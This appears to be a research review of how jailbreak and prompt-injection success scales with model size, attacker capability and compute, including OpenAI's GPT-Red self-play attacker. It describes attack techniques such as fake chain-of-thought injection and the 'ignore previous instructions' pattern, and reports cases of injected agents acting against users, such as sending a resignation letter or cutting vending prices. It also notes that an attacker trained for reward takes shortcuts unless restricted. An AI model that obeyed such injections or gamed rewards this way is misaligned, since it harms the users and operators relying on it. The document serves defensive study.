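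A developer probably gives all sizes of a model similar safety training, so comparisons within one family help isolate the effect of size. In these comparisons, larger models are often easier, rather than harder, to jailbreak. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) found this in every family it compared except Llama 3. In *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025), an attack that exploits the target's reasoning succeeded roughly 8 to 12 percentage points more often on larger models, depending on the set of requests. Both papers suggest that larger models are more vulnerable because they are better at doing what they are asked.

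These attacks are specific tricks tested on models that are now old, so the results may not carry over. Still, the fits in Panfilov and colleagues' appendix show a similar pattern for Llama 3.1. They imply that the strongest attacker in the study succeeds 69% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter version and 85% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version, even though the larger model scores higher on MMLU-Pro (0.59 versus 0.41).

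The forecast omits four targets: the three sizes of Llama 2 and the smaller of the first two Llama 3 models. All were much more robust than expected from their scores, even against far more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training and note that later Llama models returned to the general trend. This is encouraging because a developer can evidently improve robustness without waiting for a more capable model.

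However, Llama 2 was notorious for refusing harmless requests, so some of its robustness made it less useful. Its robustness also depended on the test conditions. The targets in this study had a protective instruction and always gave their single most likely answer. Llama 2 was far less robust when its answers were chosen more randomly, as the repeated plain requests described earlier showed.

### What people bring that an exam does not measure

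The assumed score of 0.898 is meant to represent human ability, but nobody has shown that good human attackers would score 0.898 or that higher scorers would attack better. Very few people could answer 90% of questions across law, chemistry and history, and a talented jailbreaker might do poorly on all three. If attack success depends mainly on persuasion and psychological insight, as the social-science result may indicate, a general exam is a poor way to place people on the curve.

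FAR.AI's specialists often broke through Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5. The two models score 0.910 and 0.915 respectively on Vals AI's leaderboard, both above the assumed human level, and half a percentage point on an exam cannot explain such different results. The specialists also had ready-made building blocks and software, as any serious human attacker now would, which makes "a human of fixed ability" a rather artificial idea.

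People also learn from one task to the next. In the study, every attack started from scratch on each request, whereas a person who finds a trick that works will try it on other requests. Kurakin and colleagues measured how much this kind of learning helps automated attackers. They gave their agents a library of attack strategies, empty at the start, and tested them on 100 prompt-injection scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 attempts when the library stayed empty, and in 95% when the agents could add each new success to it. For a weaker attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash itself, the rate rose from 9% to 39%. Learning across tasks thus greatly increased success without any change in the attacker's general ability.

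The best sign that human attackers are falling behind comes from the same paper, which describes human red-teaming as close to saturation. But that judgement rests on a static test of old competition attacks, which doesn't show how well the same people would do if they could devise new attacks against the new models. Live competitions are better evidence, and in them more capable models have not always been more robust.

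The forecast is probably right about the direction, at least for people who work by hand. I would not rely on it for a date or a percentage.

### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have repeated the whole study on the models of 2026, but two papers test parts of it. Kurakin and colleagues studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and their results support the finding about attackers. They report that agents running on the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, checked the shared leaderboard more often than the other attackers' agents and converged sooner on promising approaches. They were also better at presenting the unwanted action as a necessary step in the user's task and at wording it to avoid suspicion.

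The same data give much less support to the idea that the capability gap alone determines whether attacks succeed. If it did, every model should succeed about equally often when attacking itself, because the gap is zero. Within 150 attempts, Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded against itself in 83% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 18%, 3.8 Flash in 27% and Argon in 13%. The big drop came between 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, two successive versions of the same product.

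Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did worse still. Even the weakest Gemini attacker succeeded against them in more than 90% of scenarios, although these models score well on standard tests of ability. Most of these differences must therefore come from something other than general ability, most likely training against this kind of attack.

Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used two of the same attack methods, TAP and PAP, against three Anthropic models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The attackers were fairly small open models with their refusals removed, and they tried 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Franco ran PAP as a single persuasive message per request, so its success rates are not comparable with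 those from 25 attempts.

Across both methods, attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. The curve predicts low rates when attackers are this much weaker than their targets. It also predicts a slightly lower rate for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, because Fable 5.1 has a slightly higher MMLU-Pro score, but the actual rate was about three times as high.

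Most of the difference came from persuasion. A single persuasive message succeeded on 0.42% of requests against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Tree search succeeded on 5.02% and 8.75% respectively, and part of that gap exists because Fable 5 more often gave no reply. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1.

Franco points out that the comparison is flawed because Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker than the other two models did, as the original was no longer the strongest available. But a stronger attacker should do better with both methods, and the change was far larger for persuasion. Fable 5.1 also became more resistant to tree search on child-safety requests, which a better attacker cannot explain. The direction of the result is therefore fairly believable, and a developer can evidently release a more capable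 model that is easier to persuade, but the comparison is not a reliable measure of the size of the change.

### Old systems and fixed testers

The finding about attackers implies that a deployed model becomes much less safe as more capable attackers become available, even if the model never changes. Suppose a company deploys a model that scores 0.80. On the median line, an attacker that scores 0.62 succeeds 9% of the time, one that scores 0.80 succeeds 31% of the time, and one that scores 0.898 succeeds 64% of the time.

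Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 21% of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash, and in 69% when it was Argon. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears, since anyone can remove such a model's refusals and use it to attack. A company can patch or withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

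Testers who keep using the same attacker will probably see its success rate fall with each new generation of targets. Some of the decline may be progress in safety, but some may only mean that the targets have become more capable relative to the attacker. Testers can't separate the two using the success rate alone, so they may mistake a wider capability gap for progress in safety.

Testing with increasingly strong attackers to see whether success is rising is a natural precaution, but it doesn't always give a warning. The three Flash models all failed completely against Gemini 4 Argon, and only Argon itself succeeded.

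## How attack and defence respond to more computing power

Attackers and developers can both use more computing power without waiting for a more capable model. An attacker can search for longer or try more often. A developer can train a larger model, train it on attacks, or let it reason for longer before it answers. If each extra unit of computing power helps developers more than attackers, enough of it should eventually make a model secure. If it helps attackers more, developers can only delay them by using more.

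### Larger models and longer attacks

In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much attack and defence each gain from more computing power, using the same models for both. They used Pythia, a family of open models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters that share the same training data and procedure. They gave each model a new output layer with two possible answers, then trained the model on tasks such as recognising spam or deciding whether an IMDB film review was positive. These tasks need no judge to decide whether an attack worked, because an attack succeeds if the model classified a text correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

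The attacker could add ten tokens to the end of the text, chosen at random or with the gradient method of 2023. On the IMDB task, the gradient attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. Larger models were not always harder to attack, however. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

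The attacker's returns were much steadier. Each doubling of the computing power spent on an attack multiplied the odds of success by a roughly constant factor, which on most tasks was smaller for larger models. But with enough steps, the gradient attack succeeded nearly every time against models of any size.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks on itself, was a far better use of the developer's computing power. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 texts, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They then attacked the improved model with more search steps, because attacks with fewer steps soon stopped working.

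On the IMDB task, using about thirty times as much computing power for a model's original training cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training cut it from 95% to 2% and used less than 2% as much computing power as the original training. The adversarial training result also came from a harder test, because the test attack ran for twice as many steps as any attack used in that training.

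Some of this robustness carried over to unfamiliar attacks. When the attacker inserted the ten tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, larger models kept improving with more training, while some of the smallest levelled off or got worse. Training on random tokens gave little protection against the gradient attack, which still succeeded at least half the time against all but one of the models. The random attack may have been too different from the gradient attack, or too weak to teach the models much.

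### Why the lines do not cross

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the computing power an attacker needs against the computing power the developer spends on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so the slope s describes a power law:

attack cost ∝ (training cost)^s

At a slope of 1, a developer who spends ten times as much forces the attacker to spend ten times as much. At a slope of 0.8, the attacker needs only 6.3 times as much, because 10^0.8 = 6.3. After three tenfold increases at that slope, the developer spends 1,000 times the original amount and the attacker about 250 times.

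On IMDB the slope was below 1, so attackers gained on developers as both used more computing power. On spam it was about 1 for smaller models and possibly lower for larger ones. Howe and colleagues plot these slopes but do not give their values, so the size of the attacker's advantage is hard to state exactly. Their revised paper, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), added Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and again reported a slope below 1.

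The attacker also starts far ahead. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on the same experiments, Gleave (2024) described the slope more generously, as roughly proportional, but noted that defence still took orders of magnitude more computing power than attack. Suppose an attack uses a millionth as much computing power as the training meant to stop it. At a slope of 1 that ratio never changes, and at a slope of 1.5 the two amounts would become equal only after the developer had increased its training computing power a trillionfold. A better slope alone would help little in practice. Developers need training methods that produce much more robustness for the same computing power, which would raise the whole line.

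Equal computing power may be too strict a standard, though. A developer trains a model once to protect against all attackers, while the computing power plotted for an attack covers one text with a 5% chance of success, so an attacker would need about 20 such attempts on average to succeed once. But attackers can share a method that works on many requests, so only the first has to search for it.

Howe and colleagues suggest a more useful threshold, the point at which attacking a model costs as much as training one without safeguards. For many purposes, an attacker can already download an open model and remove its refusals, so developers of closed models mainly need to make attacks expensive for tasks that open models cannot yet do. Whether they can do so depends on the absolute cost of attacks, which these experiments did not measure. Making an attack 100 times as expensive matters much more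 if it originally cost $10,000 than if it cost one cent.

The experiments also covered only classifiers, most of them small by current standards. The results apply fairly directly to filters, which are also classifiers, but are less informative about chat models that an attacker can persuade. Gleave thought that enough adversarial training might eliminate attacks that add odd strings of tokens, but that attacks resembling social engineering could get worse as models become more capable.

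### Trying the same request many times

An attacker can also use computing power without any clever search. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), the attacker makes many random variations of a forbidden request and submits them until one works. Which variations work seems to be a matter of chance, since the successful ones had no clear connection with the content of the request, and models shown successful and failed variations could not tell them apart.

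Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed the results for 159 harmful requests. As the number of attempts k grew, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell roughly as a power law, k^−b, for versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. This was puzzling because a request that succeeds with probability p per attempt has a probability (1 − p)^k of failing all k attempts, which falls exponentially, much faster than any power law. For each request taken separately, the fall was indeed exponential.

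The power law appears when requests with very different values of p are averaged. After k attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/k have been broken, so the survivors are mostly those with p below about 1/k. The overall survival rate therefore depends on how many requests have a p close to zero. In symbols, if f(p) is the distribution of p across requests, the average survival rate is

S(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

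For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). If f(p) behaves like C × p^(b−1) near zero, the integral for large k comes to

S(k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where C is a constant and Γ is the gamma function, which for a given b is just another constant. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, that a power law in k requires this kind of distribution near zero.

The table compares a hypothetical set of requests with b = 0.5 to one in which every request has the same p, about 2.3%. In both sets, 10% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts.

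| Attempts per request | Unbroken if all requests have the same p | Unbroken if survival falls as k^−0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 1% | 7.1% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | practically none | 0.1% |

In the mixed case, the attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to cut the number of unbroken requests to a tenth. That is slow progress for a tester who wants to break every request on a list. A real attacker usually cares about one request, and the number of attempts needed then depends almost entirely on whether p for that request is one in ten or one in a million.

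A developer faces a similar calculation. Because survival depends mainly on k multiplied by p, an attacker can overcome a defence that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed by making ten times as many attempts. This is weak protection if attempts are nearly free. But the company that hosts the model then has ten times as many suspicious requests to notice, which may be worth more than the extra computing cost.

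Schaeffer and colleagues used the same reasoning to make forecasts with less computing power. They first estimated how p is distributed, then calculated the power law from that distribution. On artificial data with a known answer, this gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line directly, or the same accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computing power. A tester with limited computing power could therefore estimate what a much more persistent attacker would achieve. However, a request with p = 0.0001 will probably have no successes in 100 attempts, so the forecast relies on an assumed shape for the part of the distribution that matters most.

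The power law itself is also in doubt. Llama 3 8B broke much faster than a power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded within the available attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline in failures. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law in general. Other researchers had seen the decline turn exponential at large numbers of attempts, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited size of the test sets. This makes mathematical sense because any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attacker has made enough attempts to have a good chance of breaking it, the remaining failures decline exponentially. A power law fitted to 159 requests may therefore describe a useful range of attempts, but it can't be extended indefinitely.

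Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts one harmless reply in 1,000, after 1,000 attempts it will report success on about 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated plain requests to Llama 2, the judge that looks for refusal phrases reported success on every request, but they put the rate at 42% from their own informal reading. They think repetition does uncover harmful answers that safety training has made rare, but they do not establish how many of the extra successes are incoherent text that the judge wrongly accepted.

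### Longer reasoning as a defence

Developers can also spend computing power when a model is used, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, without adversarial training for the tasks and without telling the models what kind of attack to expect. Longer reasoning made the models more robust against a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. They report important exceptions, including settings in which more reasoning did not help. They also devised new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

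Later work found that this defence depends on hiding the model's reasoning from the attacker. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) controlled the reasoning length of smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, and found that longer reasoning made them more robust too. But when the attacker could see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made them less robust.

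This may be because each step of the reasoning has a small chance of containing something harmful, so a longer chain is more likely to include it. An attacker who can read the chain does not need the harmful content to appear in the final answer. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution, because Wu and Xiang point out that some attacks extract it and that a model may call tools while it is still reasoning. An injected instruction could then cause harm before the model finishes reasoning.

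*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that longer reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. Models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training, therefore gain more from it than less robust ones. Consistent with this, less robust models began to benefit when the researchers weakened the attack, which kept the inputs closer to the training data. If the hypothesis is right, developers cannot replace adversarial training with longer reasoning.

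Adversarial training uses computing power once, whereas longer reasoning uses more of it for every answer, nearly all of which go to honest users. Longer reasoning often improves ordinary answers too, so some of the robustness may need no computing power beyond what those improvements already justify. Reasoning beyond that point is expensive for the developer, who usually cannot tell in advance which requests need it.

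### What a successful attack costs

The number of attempts is a crude measure of an attacker's effort, because one step of a gradient search can take far more computation than sending a ready-made template. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the arithmetic operations needed for an attack to succeed on half of a list of harmful requests. The table gives the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations per request. The last column shows how often attacks succeeded within ten steps against the smallest and largest models.

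| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Success, smallest and largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99% and 73% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99% and 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99% and 94% |

The larger model takes 20 times as much computation to break by gradient search, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size strongly deters attacks that need a lot of computation and does little against less demanding ones. The first half of this conclusion needs some qualification because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, and each step of the search takes roughly 15 times as much computation. Most of the twentyfold increase therefore comes from running a bigger model. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring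 the computation used in attacks as a share of the computation originally used to train each model.

The exact totals also look doubtful. Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula implies that their judge, a model with 8 billion parameters that reads about 2,000 tokens, would need about 32 trillion operations to check a single answer. That is more than the total computation reported for any template attack in the table. But the last column doesn't depend on this accounting, and it supports the same conclusion about attacks that use little computing power.

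More training does not always increase the computing power an attack needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model available at several stages of its training. After the stage that trained it on example answers, templates succeeded on 50% of requests within ten attempts. After two further stages, which trained it on preferences between answers and then by reinforcement learning, templates succeeded on 90%, and the computing power needed to reach a 50% success rate had halved. Safety training can also protect a model against one kind of attack and weaken it against another. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to resist attacks written in ordinary language resisted PAIR better, but the success rate of gradient search rose from 36% to 67%. Breaking this version on harassment took about five times as much computing power as breaking it on cybercrime.

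More computing power does not always make attacks succeed either. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed gradient attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The attacks worked on 15% of requests, and searching further on the small model hardly improved that rate. An attacker without access to the target's weights may reach a success rate that more computing power does not raise.

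Attackers need very few attempts to jailbreak some current models. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested 30 published jailbreaks, allowing up to five attempts per request. When the attacker tried the jailbreaks in order of past success, the first attempt worked on 92% of requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 99% succeeded within five. GPT-5.2 was harder to jailbreak, at 36% on the first attempt and 77% within five. Having a language model choose the order for each request raised the GPT-5.2 figures to 39% and 79%.

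This small gain suggests that ranking attacks by past success rates is nearly enough when the target has no added defences. Better ordering helped more when a defence made that ranking unreliable. Against one defence designed to infer the real intention behind a request, it raised first-attempt success by 19 percentage points. For outside testers with little money, choosing attacks well may be a cheaper way to improve results than running more of them.

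Few papers convert any of this into money. FAR.AI's prices per universal jailbreak are useful partly because a developer can compare them with what a jailbreak might be worth to someone. But they do not show how much it would cost to break a model that withstands every known technique.

### Could defenders win at higher levels of spending?

Howe and colleagues measured the slopes over a limited range of spending, and the balance might change beyond it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the balance does change as investment grows in some conflicts. They use contest success functions, which calculate an attacker's chance of winning from how much each side invests. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

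A small calculation illustrates how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the developer each find any given flaw with probability q, independently of each other. The developer fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker has found it and the developer has not, which has probability q(1 − q). The chance that at least one of the ten is usable is

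1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10

When both sides search very little, the attacker probably finds nothing. When both search moderately, the attacker finds several flaws, some of which the developer has missed. When both search thoroughly, the developer has already found nearly everything, so the attacker's search no longer helps.

This pattern depends on fixes working. If a fix fails with probability 20%, the chance that the attacker can use a given flaw becomes q(1 − 0.8q). At high levels of effort, as q approaches 1, that chance approaches 20% instead of zero.

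| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker succeeds if every fix works | Attacker succeeds if 80% of fixes work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 95% | 39% | 92% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

Language models fit the second case better than the first. A programmer can often remove a software flaw completely, but adversarial training usually only makes an attack less likely to work. An attacker can compensate by trying more times. Later training can also undo a fix, as it may have done with Tulu 3. A new model may bring new weaknesses, so developers have to repeat much of the search with each release, possibly before they have reached the level of effort at which defence starts to win.

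The number of flaws is another uncertain assumption. Defenders can find and fix ten flaws, but a language model has a practically endless number of possible inputs. Whether defenders can fix the model's flaws depends on how many distinct weaknesses lie behind the successful attacks. FAR.AI's experts mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already found, which suggests that this number may be manageable for known kinds of jailbreak. For agents, it probably grows with every new tool.

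The calculation gives both sides an equal chance of finding each flaw, but a developer usually has better access and a larger budget. The calculation also leaves out protections that a developer can add outside the model, such as a permission check written in ordinary code, which can be fixed as completely as any other software. Gleave urged the largest developers to try adversarial training with far more computing power than a non-profit such as FAR.AI could afford, and OpenAI's work on GPT-Red is the largest published attempt so far.

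## Training a model to attack other models: GPT-Red

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, mainly by prompt injection. OpenAI announced it in July 2026 and uses it only internally, both to measure how easily an attacker could hijack a new model and to write attacks for training that model. Wallace and colleagues call its training run the largest yet documented for safety. They expect practice against more robust models to produce better attackers, which would in turn help make later models more robust. If they are right, red-teaming could speed up as models improve.

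### OpenAI's earlier attackers

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to attempt both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. Injections had been hard to automate because an attacker's goal may be almost anything the user did not ask for, and no single grader could recognise success at every goal. The researchers had one model brainstorm goals and trained another to achieve them, with rewards that depended on the goal.

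GPT-Red's closest predecessor attacked ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that reads web pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacker drafted an injection, sent it to a simulator, and received a full record of the agent's simulated reasoning and actions. The attacker could revise the injection and test it again several times before it chose a final attack. In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive instead.

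Access to the agent's reasoning gave OpenAI an advantage over outside attackers, who never see it. Some of the attacks used strategies that OpenAI had not seen from its human testers or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but still described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Such attackers then became a regular part of training OpenAI's production models. The GPT-Red paper dates this from GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's announcement from GPT-5.3.

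### One round of training

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its targets train together, and the run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a target model to carry it out.
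2. It picks a place where untrusted text could enter, such as the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the target send out a secret key. The attacker usually also sees the user's latest message and the original text that it will alter.
3. The attacker drafts injections, tries them on the target, and submits one.
4. Programs and other models check that the attack is valid. It may have to fit the format of a real tool's reply, for example. An invalid attack earns nothing.
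5. The program inserts the attack, and the target carries on with its task from that point. The earlier practice runs do not count.
6. The program scores both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker earns a reward if it gets the target to take the intended action. The target earns a reward only if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task, so it can't do well by refusing to read email. Neither model earns a reward if, for instance, the target ignores the injection but books the wrong meeting.

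An attacker trained for a reward will take any shortcut it finds, so the validity check limits what GPT-Red may edit. GPT-Red may change only one tool reply or a few unimportant files, and it may not change the user's standing instructions. Without these limits, it could earn the reward by editing parts of the task that no outsider could reach.

During training, the attacker's success against a given target rose and fell repeatedly as the target learned to resist one strategy and the attacker moved on to another. Early attacks crudely ordered the target to ignore previous instructions. Later ones included the fake chain of thought, where the injected text imitates the target's private reasoning and the target acts on it as if it were its own. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell discovered this attack independently at about the same time.

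A smaller experiment gives the best evidence that self-play itself helps. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and a model that trained alongside the target. The third made the target robust fastest and left it the most robust at the end. An attacker trained against a fixed target became good at beating that target but worse at beating others.

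### Trying drafts on the target

An attacker with 100 queries can make 100 unrelated attempts or use each reply to improve the next attempt. Wallace and colleagues compared the two methods using the same attacking model. Using replies to improve later attempts succeeded more often for the same number of queries, and the advantage grew with more queries.

In one attack, GPT-Red found a target's secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible values. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so independent guesses would take thousands of attempts on average. If each reply reveals which half of the remaining range contains the PIN, 14 questions are enough.

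GPT-Red can also write and run programs. In one exercise, the target had to report the first car brand in a message, and GPT-Red had to make it report the wrong one. GPT-Red wrote a script that tried five wordings five times each. Four worked every time, and the fifth worked only once. The submitted attack has to work in a fresh run, so this testing helps GPT-Red avoid wordings that succeeded once by luck.

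### Many targets and many tasks

With only one target, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, much as Perez and colleagues' question-writer had kept repeating one word in 2022. Wallace and colleagues therefore added targets that were robust to different kinds of attack. No single kind of attack then earned a reward against every target, and the attacker did better by looking for each target's particular weakness. To check this, the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed models and tried the attacks it had found for one model on the other eight, and many of them did not transfer.

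OpenAI took most of the tasks from the large collections of exercises it already had for teaching its models ordinary skills, such as web research, coding, and using email, calendars and other software. The training program turns each one into a security exercise by pausing it when a tool replies and letting the attacker edit the reply. A developer who teaches agents a new skill therefore gets much of the matching security training with little extra work.

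Every new tool gives attackers another way in, and this approach is a promising way to address that. But it covers only the tools and situations for which the developer has already written exercises, and attackers can target others.

OpenAI used the same approach for images. The attacker has an image generator and must leave the user's task solvable, so it might produce a realistic coffee receipt with a malicious web address on it. For jailbreaks, a model compares the target's answer with the most harmful answer possible. The program rejects requests that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a translation. This excludes the kind of false success that Nguyen and colleagues found in published jailbreak results.

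### How strong is the attacker?

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. Wallace and colleagues removed the injections that people had written and had GPT-Red write new ones to attack GPT-5.1. In OpenAI's announcement, they report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

They also tested GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red was trained from. It did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack without trying it first, and much better when it could query the target. GPT-Red, with the same access, did better still. GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes partly from access to the target, and the rest comes from training.

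The comparison with people is harder to interpret. The announcement gives the share of scenarios broken, but the paper calls the same measure an average attack success rate. The two can differ greatly, because a crowd can easily break a scenario in which most individual attacks fail. The 13% figure is therefore probably a poor guide to what a large group of people could break between them. Wallace and colleagues deny that GPT-Red is better than people in general.

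In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attempted ten data-theft tasks against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. They could choose which task to try next and apply what they learned from one task to another. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. Each attacker had only three runs, but the result is consistent with the comparison on the competition scenarios.

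OpenAI tested GPT-Red outside the laboratory on Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The successful attack included false information identifying the sender as a trusted administrator.

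The simulation closely resembled the real system, and most outside attackers would have to build their own. Still, an attack that works in a simulation and then on a live business is better evidence than another benchmark score. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it announced GPT-Red.

### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, which comes in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna. Wallace and colleagues then ran several tests that differed in how much was new to the model.

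| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Red's strongest saved attacks | The more successful half of the attacks; training used the weaker half | Resisted 50% to 89%, across this test and the next two |
| New tasks in familiar areas | One set of tasks from each area, such as web search | As above |
| Coding with elevated tool use | The whole area | As above |
| Fresh attacks by GPT-Red on the competition scenarios | The scenarios, but not the attacker | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
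| People's attacks from the competition | The attacks and the scenarios | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| Saved fake chain-of-thought attacks | Probably only the individual attacks | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The best scores come from the easier kinds of test. GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks much like the fake chains of thought, while GPT-5.1 had not. The human attacks were a fixed list, so they share the weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in all such lists. The scores of 50% to 89% better indicate how the model handles unfamiliar attacks, and in the worst case nearly half of those attacks may still have worked. However, those tests deliberately used strong attacks, and grading errors would keep any model below 100% on some of them.

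In August, OpenAI published more exact figures for the fresh attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI switched off the safeguards outside the model for these tests, so a real attacker should succeed less often.

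But these are averages over single attempts, so they aren't comparable with the 84% of scenarios that GPT-Red broke on GPT-5.1. An attacker who keeps trying succeeds much more often. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

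Direct injections, which come from the user, succeeded against Sol 0.05% of the time. This resistance does not seem to have made Sol less useful. Wallace and colleagues report that its ordinary abilities were unaffected, and that they also checked whether it had begun to refuse legitimate requests.

Some of the direct attacks are not really hijackings, though. In one, the developer forbids unusual symbols and the user asks for an answer in Chinese, which the checking program counts as a violation. In another, the developer requires valid JSON, a data format, and the user asks for 50 nested levels, which a model may miscount. Models resist such attacks better partly because they follow instructions more carefully or guess better what the checking program will accept.

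### A different result from Gray Swan

The most useful outside evidence on GPT-5.6 also comes from Gray Swan. Anthropic published the figures with its Opus 5 model, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces them. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI's own exercise had found a clear gain with each generation.

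The two tests also rank the three sizes of GPT-5.6 in opposite orders.

| Model | OpenAI's test: success per attempt | Gray Swan's test: success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The number of attempts cannot explain this. At an average success rate of 2.94% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds is at most 1 − 0.9706^15, or 36%, which is reached when every scenario is equally vulnerable. Attackers in Gray Swan's test exceeded that rate against Luna, so Gray Swan's attacks or scenarios must have been harder for Luna than OpenAI's.

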